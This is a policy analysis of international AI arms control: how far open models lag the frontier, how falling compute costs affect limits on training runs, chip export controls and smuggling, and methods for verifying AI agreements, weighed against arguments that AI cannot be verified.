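| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, many benchmarks, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by outright score |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber tasks | About 4 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open models, length of task | 4.4 months |
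| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, in HeadTopics | Major open models, general index | About 2 to 6 months |

The shortest estimates of the lag probably understate how far behind open models are. Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, and *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside providers, whose versions can be slightly worse. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 itself. On a public software-engineering benchmark, the model scored 75 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On a private one written by CAISI, it scored 42 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for Opus.

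Kimi K3 led Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, to write that China had "caught up in frontier AI", and the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce gives the remaining gap as a couple of weeks. On one widely used index, only two newer American models scored higher. But Raschka's method puts Kimi K3 95 days behind, and CAISI had to base its preliminary cyber estimate for the model on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Because American companies release new models so often, a model ranked just below the newest ones can look only weeks behind.

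All these figures measure the time between public releases, so they do not show when a developer first had the capability in private. Comparing open with closed models is also different from comparing countries, because Chinese companies also sell closed models and American companies publish the weights of some of theirs. A separate Epoch AI analysis by country found that Chinese models have lagged the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, according to *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months*, a Hacker News post by gmays.

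### The falling cost of a fixed capability

A developer that starts later usually needs less compute to reach the same level. Better model designs, data and training procedures raise algorithmic efficiency, which researchers express as the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a fixed capability. If the requirement starts at C₀ and falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is

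C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the requirement halved about every eight months, which makes g roughly 3. Their 95 per cent confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a g between 1.8 and 5.3. A competing estimate of g is about 6.

If the compute needed to train a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that first took 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 3.7 × 10²³ three years later. If it falls sixfold a year, the same capability would need about 4.6 × 10²², one-eighth as much. An agreement that banned training runs above a fixed size would gradually stop covering the capability it was meant to limit, and the parties would not know exactly how fast.

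Epoch AI's data allow a rough check. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 126 on the index in March 2023 after about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 in December 2024 after about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A higher score with less than a sixth of the compute 21 months later implies that the compute needed to reach a given score fell at least 2.9-fold a year. One pair of models is not enough to establish the rate, and their margins of error overlap. The compute figures also exclude experiments and any compute used for other models whose outputs the developer trained on.

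Prices have fallen at a similar rate. According to Business Standard, Mozilla found that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-4 dropped from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years, or about 3.7-fold a year. But this is the cost of inference, not training, and the drop also reflects cheaper chips and competition between sellers.

The uncertainty arises partly because efficiency gains depend on scale. Epoch AI notes that some innovations, such as the transformer design behind most language models, save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. A single yearly rate may therefore overstate the gains for a small developer and understate them for a large one.

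By the same formula, a developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute, and no growth in its own, would have to wait ln 10 / ln g years for algorithmic efficiency alone to close the gap. That is about 25 months if the compute requirement falls threefold a year and 15 months if it falls sixfold. Most of the measured lags are eight months or less, so later developers must also have benefited from something else, such as distillation, unusually efficient training or more compute.

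Better algorithms help the leader too, so they do not necessarily close the gap. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI thinks companies that far behind on compute probably cannot make up the difference through efficiency, so whether they catch up depends heavily on chip supply and export controls. For arms control, though, a constant gap between companies may matter less than the falling cost of a given dangerous capability. Each year more states and firms can afford to train a model with that capability, even if the leader stays just as far ahead.

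### From access to productive use

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, because people can copy technical knowledge indefinitely and chips are only a partial and temporary bottleneck. This argument is strong about access but weaker about replication, because replication also depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and find hard to write down.

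Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says the simplest explanation for Z.ai's results is that the company is very good at what it does. Researchers at Tsinghua University released the first GLM model in March 2021, more than five years before GLM-5.2. A country without such an experienced team can download the latest GLM on the day Z.ai publishes the weights, but it could not have built a comparable model a few months after the Americans did. The measured lags are for a handful of experienced companies, most of them Chinese, and do not measure how long a newcomer would take to catch up with the leader.

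Adoption is slower and harder to measure. According to Mozilla, 73 per cent of large enterprises have adopted closed models and 57 per cent use open ones, although "adopted" could mean anything from a trial to daily use. Developers can change models quickly once they have working systems. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives them access to hundreds of models, Chinese models' share of enterprise use rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent in July 2026. That figure comes from a Swiss Institute of Artificial Intelligence report, cited in an analysis by the research firm RedMonk that @IT summarises in *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. OpenRouter's customers had already learned to use AI, so the figure shows how easily they switch suppliers rather than how quickly an economy changes.

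Poorer countries face more obstacles. *AI Diffusion to Low-Middle Income Countries* (Andersson Lipcsey, 2024) compared sixteen of these countries with four richer ones on international supply chains, joint research and the exchange of knowledge between firms. It found a large gap that appeared to be narrowing. The trade data stopped at 2020 and measured general involvement in supply chains, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. The paper also cites research finding that earlier general-purpose technologies contributed to economic growth, often after a long delay.

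Armies also have to connect a model to their own data and equipment, test it, and train people to rely on it only where it is reliable. AI Frontiers suggests, however, that open models slightly behind the frontier could be good enough for most military work, including intelligence, logistics and maintenance. If so, a lead of a few months gives little protection, and the force that is better at putting such models to use has the advantage.

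Some harmful uses of AI need hardly any adoption. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A small criminal group could do this without reorganising an economy or an army. Defenders can also benefit from access to such models. When attackers broke into Hugging Face, the American company that runs the main public library of open models, the company tried to get help from closed models, but their safeguards blocked its requests, so it used a GLM model instead, according to @IT.

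For uses like these, a country needs little beyond access to the model, so the claim that AI spreads instantly is nearly right once someone publishes the weights. AISI points out that the developer can then never withdraw the model or monitor its users, and that anyone can remove the safeguards.

### Secrecy and restricted releases

Several developers made their models harder to obtain or use in 2026. Meta had published the weights of its Llama models but did not publish those of Muse Spark, released in April. Moonshot imposed stricter licence terms on Kimi K3 than on its predecessor. Alibaba published a model with 27 billion parameters under a permissive licence but restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version. RedMonk found that the wait between announcing a model and publishing its weights has generally grown, and that developers now wait more often for commercial reasons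 than for safety reasons. A licence may deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but it is much less likely to stop a foreign army that has already downloaded the weights.

Closed developers can restrict access more effectively. Epoch AI notes that the leading ones do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. They can also sell weaker versions of their models. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off, but those safeguards are on in the public versions. A foreign customer may therefore be unable to use everything a model can do.

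Restricting access also hinders distillation, which has become a subject of diplomatic dispute. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained up to 100 billion tokens this way. In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up similar accusations against Chinese companies and hinted at sanctions or a ban on American firms using Chinese models. Technology companies objected, and 235 of them soon signed a letter against restrictions on open models, according to @IT. Developers that complain of distillation usually cite a breach of their terms of service, because it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights.

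The estimated lags so far show no clear slowdown in the spread of AI capabilities. Epoch AI's estimate for general capabilities rose from three months in 2023–25 to four months in early 2026, while AISI's estimate for cyber capabilities fell. AISI cautions that its result cannot be used to predict how soon open models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made unusually large advances in cyber capability in April 2026.

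Secrecy could still have a larger effect later. Epoch AI expects frontier companies to increasingly use their own best models to speed up their research, which could widen their lead even if the gap in compute stays the same. Keeping those models private would make them harder to distil, but it would also give others more reason to steal them. Outsiders would also find it harder to measure the lead, because benchmark comparisons cover only the models they can test.

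## What physical evidence does advanced AI development leave?

A developer can keep a model private, but training it still takes chips, a building to house them and a great deal of electricity. Other states can look for these without testing the model or even knowing that it exists.

### From lithography machines to data centres

Chipmakers build an AI chip in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the wafer with light, and other machines etch the pattern into the surface. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, uses ASML's machines to make most of the world's advanced AI chips, including those of Nvidia, the leading designer. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies data fast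 enough to keep it busy. Nearly all of this memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

The later stages have many more suppliers. Numerous companies assemble servers, and a data centre can run on electricity from any kind of power station. The best place to start counting AI chips is therefore at the few plants that make them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. They argue that the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor, while developers may learn to spread one training run over many sites. They wrote the report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers advanced AI a threat to human survival.

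China is trying to build its own supply chain. SMIC, its largest chipmaker, produces AI chips for Huawei, but export restrictions have kept SMIC from buying ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. With older machines, it has to expose the finest layers several times, which slows production and causes more defects. Chips that China both makes and uses never cross a border, so no exporter or customs officer counts them. Inspectors would need access to Chinese plants to include these chips in an international register.

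### Export controls and smuggling

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Its aim is to hold back a rival, not to verify an agreement, but the officials who enforce the controls need much of the same information as treaty inspectors would, including who holds the chips and where.

The controls have both loosened and tightened. In January 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ended the presumption against selling China chips like Nvidia's H200, and officials now consider each application on its merits (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. About three weeks later, it said it had stopped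 these shipments, without explaining why. The United States still bars exports of Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell and Rubin chips to China.

dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* describes two main ways around US export controls on AI chips. Smugglers buy chips supposedly for use in a permitted country and then send them to China, and Chinese customers rent computing power in data centres abroad.

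The largest smuggling allegations concern Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore. Excélsior's *Nvidia vigilará sus chips en el extranjero para evitar contrabando hacia China* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Megaspeed helped move about $12 billion of Nvidia processors to China between March 2024 and June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and US authorities were still investigating in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang says Nvidia wants to ‘get to the bottom’*.

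Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had previously denied that chips were being diverted to China. On 1 December he acknowledged under oath that some had been, according to a congressman quoted in The Korea Times' *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China* (2026). Huang also said that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed had not diverted any. More than a year after the alleged shipments, neither the American government nor the company that sold the chips had established where they were.

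Renting computing capacity was legally less clear than smuggling. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover this service, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 changed this. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on physical exports.

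Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China access to more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. If each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, they could perform 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, about a quarter of what Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek V4-Pro needed.

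Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the threshold also applies to the combined capacity of data centres that share work over a network. The rule adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It can also cover chips already installed abroad if the data centre starts renting them to Chinese companies, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers have to keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. Enforcement depends on these records because nobody can see from outside a data centre who is renting its computers.

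Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". His remark suggests that Chinese-made chips could not yet replace foreign ones. The Indian Express also describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that the developers had trained them on Blackwell chips. If the method proves reliable, published weights could reveal what hardware a developer used. The method would not show whether the developer had smuggled the chips or rented them abroad, and a developer could avoid the test by keeping its weights private.

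### Counting chips and weighing plutonium

Advanced chips, like fissile material, are scarce and hard to make, but they are easier to account for because they can be counted. Measurement error at a large plutonium plant can exceed a bomb's worth of material, whereas a site that declares 10,000 chips should have exactly 10,000, apart from any it can show have failed or moved. Nvidia also builds a digital certificate into each of its data-centre chips, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), so an inspector can tell individual chips apart.

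An undeclared chip is much harder to find than undeclared uranium because it isn't radioactive and leaves no particles for inspectors to swab. It gives off heat while running, but so does all electrical equipment.

Finding AI chips is weak evidence of advanced AI development, because hospitals, banks, film studios and universities all have lawful uses for them. A company can also train a model on a set of chips one week and simulate the weather on them the next. By contrast, a state without nuclear weapons has far fewer innocent reasons to hold plutonium.

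A few kilograms of plutonium may be enough for a bomb, but nobody can train a frontier model on a few dozen stolen chips. Chip inspectors could therefore tolerate small losses, as long as they did not add up to a large hidden stock.

### The size of a training run

Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The example assumes that each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40 per cent of an H200's peak speed, and that it draws 1.4 kW, including its share of the power for servers, networking and cooling. The developer would need

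5 × 10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 145,000 chips

and about 200 MW of power, as much as 170,000 average American homes. The table shows what happens if the compute needed for the same capability falls threefold or sixfold a year, the two estimates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier, while the chips stay the same.

| Case | Compute (FLOP) | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | 200 MW |
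| Two years later, threefold a year | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 16,000 | 23 MW |
| Two years later, sixfold a year | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 4,000 | 6 MW |

A 200 MW site needs a large grid connection or its own power plant, and enough cooling equipment that analysts can recognise it from above. Many ordinary factories and data centres draw 23 MW. The 4,000 chips in the last row would fill about 500 servers, which could fit in one hall of a commercial data centre. A developer who could wait a year instead of 100 days would need only about 1,100 chips and 1.5 MW. More efficient chips would reduce the power further.

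These smaller runs would only match the first model. If the leading developers keep building bigger sites to train better models, satellites should continue to find those sites. Projects become hard to see when followers want a capability that the leaders had two years earlier. That is a serious gap if the capability was dangerous enough for states to restrict it.

At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the $12 billion of hardware in the Megaspeed smuggling allegations would be about 300,000 chips. That is about twice what the first run needs and 75 times what the smallest one needs. Counting at the chip plants would have to be continuous, because a single plant could make enough chips for the first run in about a day. If each wafer yields 50 usable chips, the run's 145,000 chips take 2,900 wafers, and a plant that processes 100,000 wafers a month handles about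 3,300 a day.

### Six ways to check

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to verify limits on AI, sorted by how much cooperation each needs from the state under suspicion. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on computing that uses thousands of chips for several months. It gives inspectors two tasks, which resemble the two halves of nuclear safeguards. They must check that declared work is what its owner claims, and that nobody is doing large-scale work in secret.

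| Method | What it can show | Access needed | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and energy monitoring | That a large site exists, and roughly how much computing it could do | None for satellites; meters or grid data for energy | Yes for large sites, less well for small or disguised ones |
| Chip registry | How many chips each owner should have, and where | Records from chipmakers, sellers and owners | Partly, for some exported chips |
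| Inspection | That declared chips are present and nobody has tampered with them | Entry to data centres and chip plants | Yes, if the host agrees |
| Usage logs | What the operator says each chip did | Records from inside the data centre | Operators can keep them, but outsiders cannot yet confirm them reliably |
| Re-running samples | That declared work gives the declared result | Code, data and saved weights, on computers both sides trust | Only in pilot projects |
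| Hardware that attests to its own use | A chip's identity and rough location and, in stronger designs, its work | Secure chips, or devices attached to them | Identity and location for cooperative owners; work only in research |

### Looking for data centres from outside

Commercial satellites can show details less than a metre across, which is enough to identify large cooling units and follow construction. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so infrared sensors may find a data centre that its owner has hidden from ordinary cameras. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared particularly promising but acknowledge that a state could conceal the cooling or put the site next to another large user of power.

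Electricity use gives a rough estimate of how much computing a site has done. Under the assumptions in the example, the chips perform about 2.9 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. The first run would use about 490 gigawatt-hours in 100 days, and an analyst who knew that could calculate that it took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But if the chips were twice as efficient as the analyst believed, the true amount of computing would be twice the estimate. The analyst would also have to guess how much of the electricity went to training. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that such measurements may detect only large violations and that converting energy into FLOP needs more research.

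Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to more robust methods, and Scher and Thiergart expect covert data centres to be hard to detect. These views are fairly close, because the chance of detection depends on a site's size. Someone looking for a 200 MW site has a good chance of finding it, but a 6 MW site would be one of many buildings that use that much power.

### Registering and inspecting chips

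A chip registry would record each AI chip when it leaves the plant, then every sale, move and disposal. It would also have to include chips already in use, which owners would declare and inspectors would check. Governments have some of the necessary data, such as customs records, which can show a country importing many more chips than its known data centres need. Wasil and colleagues compare this to the American Blue Lantern programme, in which officials check buyers of exported defence equipment before and after delivery. Customs records do not cover chips that a country makes itself.

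MIRI's *Summary* of the report by Scher and Thiergart says that states could begin physical inspections almost immediately. Inspectors would count chips, look for signs of tampering, and install cameras to show whether anyone later took chips away. They would not need to count every chip. Suppose 4,000 of the 145,000 chips at a declared site have gone missing. The chance of finding at least one gap by checking 110 places at random is

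1 − (1 − 4,000/145,000)¹¹⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

The inspectors would have to test the chips rather than rely on serial-number labels, which can be moved. In one smuggling case, according to dpa-AFX, US prosecutors allege that smugglers moved the labels onto dummy servers to hide that the real ones had gone to China. However well inspectors sample a declared site, they also learn nothing about chips at an undeclared one, a problem nuclear inspectors had in Iraq.

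People may be the best source of evidence about hidden sites. Three of the six "layers" of verification that Baker and colleagues propose are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. States have long experience with all three and could use them without new technology. But nobody can predict how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

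### Checking what the chips did

Counting chips shows what a site could do, not what it did. To find out, a data centre could log the work of every chip, much as a nuclear plant keeps accounts of its material. The aim of this "compute accounting" is to show that too little time is left over for a prohibited training run:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − chip-hours of confirmed work

In 100 days, 145,000 chips provide 348 million chip-hours. The 16,000-chip run in the example would take about 38 million, or 11 per cent, and the 4,000-chip run less than 10 million, or just under 3 per cent. To rule out the smaller run, the operator would therefore have to account for more than 97 per cent of the chip-hours. Even an honest operator might have trouble doing this, because chips break down and sit idle. As algorithms improve, the share that can be left unaccounted for shrinks.

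The logs also have to be true. An inspector could test them by repeating a small part of the declared work. During training, developers regularly save a copy of the weights. The inspector would choose two consecutive copies, start from the first, run the declared code on the declared data, and see whether the result matched the second. If an operator divided its log into 100,000 pieces of work and 1,000 of them were false, repeating 300 pieces chosen at random would give a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false piece. If the pieces were equal in size, this would take 0.3 per cent of the original computing.

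Repeating the work exposes the developer's code, data and weights, so the two sides would need a computing centre that both trusted not to leak them. Small differences in how chips round numbers can also make an honest result fail to match exactly. Inspectors who allow for such differences must make sure the margin does not hide real violations. Baker and colleagues list another unsolved problem, which is how to recognise code and data designed to pass the test.

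Engineers have begun to build such systems. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a mid-2026 article by the company Amodo, describes Amodo's pilot for repeating work on a rack of H200 chips, which also uses devices that copy the data passing between machines. Another company, Lucid Computing, has equipped servers in a research cluster with monitoring that a government-funded team can try to defeat. The team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes. The article is a developer's account of its own field, and a rack is thousands of times smaller than the first run in the example.

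Scher and Thiergart also propose a simpler check that needs no access to code. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange updates to its weights, while chips that run a model for customers mainly send out text. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and limit the connections between them. For a model with a trillion weights, one full exchange of updates at two bytes each would be 2 terabytes, which would take about four and a half hours to send over a line of one gigabit per second. At that rate, 10,000 exchanges would take five years. The same line could carry millions of words per second. The limit would become less effective if developers found ways to train with fewer or smaller exchanges.

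### Chips that report on themselves

Nvidia already has a system that helps to locate its chips. In May 2026 it made Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring large groups of chips, generally available, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). Diario Libre's *Nvidia refuerza el control sobre la ubicación de sus chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia said on 30 November that specialised cloud companies outside the United States would have to use it. At that time the service covered more than 100,000 chips, fewer than the first run in the example would need.

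Customers install Nvidia's tracking software on their servers and can use the results to show US officials that they still have the chips, according to 聯合新聞網's *防走私！輝達加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*. CafeF explains that the software collects data such as power use, temperature and network delay. The chip signs the data with its built-in certificate, and Nvidia's servers check the signature. The system has no satellite positioning and cannot switch a chip off remotely.

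Network delay can put an upper limit on a chip's distance from a server, because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a question and receives the chip's signed answer after a round trip of 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 1,000 km away, which rules out mainland China. A slow answer is much weaker evidence of location, since the network may be busy.

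The check depends on a secret key inside the chip. Scher and Thiergart warn that an attacker who extracted this key could make the chip appear to be elsewhere, and MIRI says present chips could not stop a well-resourced attacker from doing so. Fleet Intelligence may therefore work well for a cloud company that wants to keep buying from Nvidia, but it would be weak evidence of where chips are if a government owned them and wanted to deceive. According to *Kann Nvidia KI-Chips orten?* (2026), American law did not yet require location checks in mid-November 2026, and the Chip Security Act was still a bill.

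A chip could also record what it computes. In one proposal, a secure processor beside each AI chip samples the chip's memory and checks it against the work the owner has declared. An enclosure disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and attach it to existing chips.

Rival states would also have to trust the hardware. China would have reason to fear that monitoring features in American chips could spy on it or disable the chips, while the United States would have to rely on devices in Chinese buildings. In their working paper, Baker and colleagues see untrusted suppliers as a severe problem for features inside the chip. They think both sides could more easily examine a separate device that reads the traffic between chips, though its strongest versions would need redesigned equipment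 around the chip. They conclude that states could "eventually" verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that states could probably get round the technical methods until research makes substantial progress.

### What physical evidence misses

Even if all these methods worked, they would establish only that a particular set of chips had performed a certain number of operations, perhaps with particular code and data, and not what the owner meant to do with the result. A model that finds software flaws can help a company repair them or an army exploit them, and the training may be identical. Baker and colleagues distinguish whether a developer obeyed a technical rule from whether the rule reduces the danger, and they study only the first.

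Monitoring power use would not reveal copies of finished weights, since a copy on a disconnected drive uses no power. Running the model requires chips, but often far fewer than training it did. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a few closely watched data centres. This could work only if nobody has already published or stolen them. The United States has moved away from controlling the files themselves. In November 2026 it formally withdrew an export classification for model weights, which was part of a January 2025 rule that the government had decided not to enforce.

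Training compute is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do. A developer can get better results by letting a model reason for longer or by running many copies at once, and neither adds to training compute. Running a model takes about two operations per weight per token, compared with six for training. The 145,000 chips in the example could therefore process about three times as many tokens in 100 days of running a model as in 100 days of training one, if they ran as efficiently. If an inspector confirmed that a site was only running models, that would rule out a new training run there, but not a large research project done by AI.

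Later training creates a similar gap. Compute limits usually focus on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. But a developer can add important skills afterwards with much less compute, for example by distillation. The developer may even have skipped pre-training by downloading someone else's open weights. An agreement would have to say whether the earlier compute counts towards the limit, and inspectors would have to work out which model the developer started from.

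Testing the finished model would measure its abilities more directly. Scher and Thiergart describe how the owner could run the model in a sealed part of the chip, where the tester could not read the weights and the owner could not alter the test. The same hardware could confirm that the tested model was the one the owner actually used, not a weaker substitute. But the tests would also have to reveal what the model could do, and according to MIRI, AI capabilities in 2026 were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

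## Is AI beyond verification, or only parts of it?

Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI by international agreement to face "insurmountable challenges", even after governments learn more about what the technology can do. Laid out step by step, their argument is:

Premise 1: Military AI systems will look like civilian ones, because any sign of a system's purpose lies inside its code.

Premise 2: To tell them apart, inspectors would need access to the inner workings of AI systems.

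Premise 3: Armed forces and businesses will use AI nearly everywhere, as part of many other technologies.

Premise 4: Access to one system's inner workings could therefore expose other military and commercial secrets.

Premise 5: States refuse inspections that put such secrets at risk.

Conclusion: States will reject the checks that limits on military AI would need, so attempts to agree on such limits will fail.

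The conclusion follows if the premises are true of whatever an agreement limits, but they are not equally true of every limit. Premise 1 matters only when an agreement allows civilian systems and bans military ones. A limit on all training runs above a certain size would apply equally to a drug company's model and an army's, so inspectors would not need to know what either model was for. They would still have to measure the run, and premises 3 to 5 would still apply to anything else they saw while measuring it. Such a limit would also restrict civilian developers who threaten nobody, which a ban on military systems would not do.

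### How far the evidence reaches

Vaynman and Volpe's data do not include AI. They describe it as a technology that enables many other capabilities, and their rules exclude such technologies. Their verdict on AI is therefore an extrapolation from narrower technologies, such as drones, cyber weapons and satellites.

The "dead zone", where they place AI, also contains only five episodes. Even if all five were independent tests and had ended without an agreement, that would happen about one time in twenty if the true chance of success were 45 per cent. The mechanism supports their verdict better, and officials themselves described it during the anti-satellite talks.

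The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, makes the related argument that Washington and Beijing committed a "category error" in their official AI statements of July 2025 by treating AI as weapons that states could count and cap. In its view, AI is a general-purpose capability, and states compete over the inputs: computing power, chip plants, talent and energy. But inspectors could count or meter all of these except talent, so the argument better explains why states might not want a cap than why nobody could verify one.

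Fujimoto and Benz identify a difficulty that is harder to avoid: AI has no objective test for whether a model will cause harm. Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat and compare with an objective standard. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside models, but their methods do not yet give results that experts would generally accept as conclusive. This is a serious problem for a promise about how a model will behave, and much less of one for a promise about how many chips a state has or how long it runs them.

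### Difficulties that nuclear inspectors have faced before

Baker is more hopeful, but considers only the training of models on thousands of specialised chips, and only checks that use mechanisms built into those chips. States might want to enforce a rule, for example, that a developer must stop training a large model once it reaches a set score on an objective test of its skill at cyberattacks. For each obstacle to checking such rules, Baker asks whether some nuclear verification system faced one at least as great and still succeeded.

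The first obstacle is secrecy. States might have to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy plants, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. The second obstacle is cost, but Baker's rough calculations put the direct cost of inspecting data centres at or below what states already accept for nuclear safeguards. The third is the lack of legal powers and precedents. Baker points out that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. Safeguards covered only research reactors before they covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

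Baker concludes that "with certain preparations" the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those that states managed in nuclear arms control. Engineers would have to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing the owner's data. Governments would also have to set up a limited verification system early, whose powers they could quickly extend if the political will arose.

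Baker's conclusion depends heavily on those preparations. It assumes that inspectors can check a chip without learning its owner's secrets, which is the hardest problem and a large part of what the pessimists dispute. Baker also compares the obstacles one at a time, using successful precedents from different nuclear systems. States without nuclear weapons opened their civilian industries to regular inspection, while the superpowers opened selected military bases to each other. An AI agreement between the United States and China might need both at once. Baker acknowledged in 2023 that states would probably accept less of a burden from AI checks than from nuclear ones, because they gave AI security a lower priority, but expected this to change if the dangers became more pressing.

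### Testing agreements against pessimistic assumptions

In the 2025 University of Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues examine several kinds of agreement under assumptions chosen to make verification difficult. They assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of computing can do. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to cover that work too.

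They find, first, that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technical advances. Existing hardware is enough for some agreements. Others, including rules on how data centres develop and run AI, would need large investments but could become verifiable within a few years. They also find that technical and political barriers together will limit agreement on some activities, especially the detailed regulation of mobile devices that use AI, such as weapons. Finally, they find that near-term research and government action could make later verification cheaper and less threatening to inspected states.

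| Kind of agreement | Example | Verifiable now? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pool resources | Working towards an international goal | Yes | Yes |
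| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to a computing emergency | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules for computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The agreements that Harack and colleagues rate as verifiable now are all forms of joint work or exchange, while agreements on mutual restraint are barely verifiable or not yet verifiable. The internet likewise helped research partnerships more than arms limits, because partners can check much of each other's contribution through the shared work.

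One proposed design for verifying rules on data-centre computing would let a state prove compliance without revealing its secrets to the other side. While the chips work, the hardware produces "cryptographic commitments", short strings that can be used later to check a piece of data but don't reveal it. The inspected state then sends the actual code and data to a neutral data centre that both sides have helped to build and secure. Computers there confirm that the material matches the commitments, test whether the computation followed the rules, and release only the result. One version relies on security features already present in some leading AI chips, and another uses new devices attached to the network.

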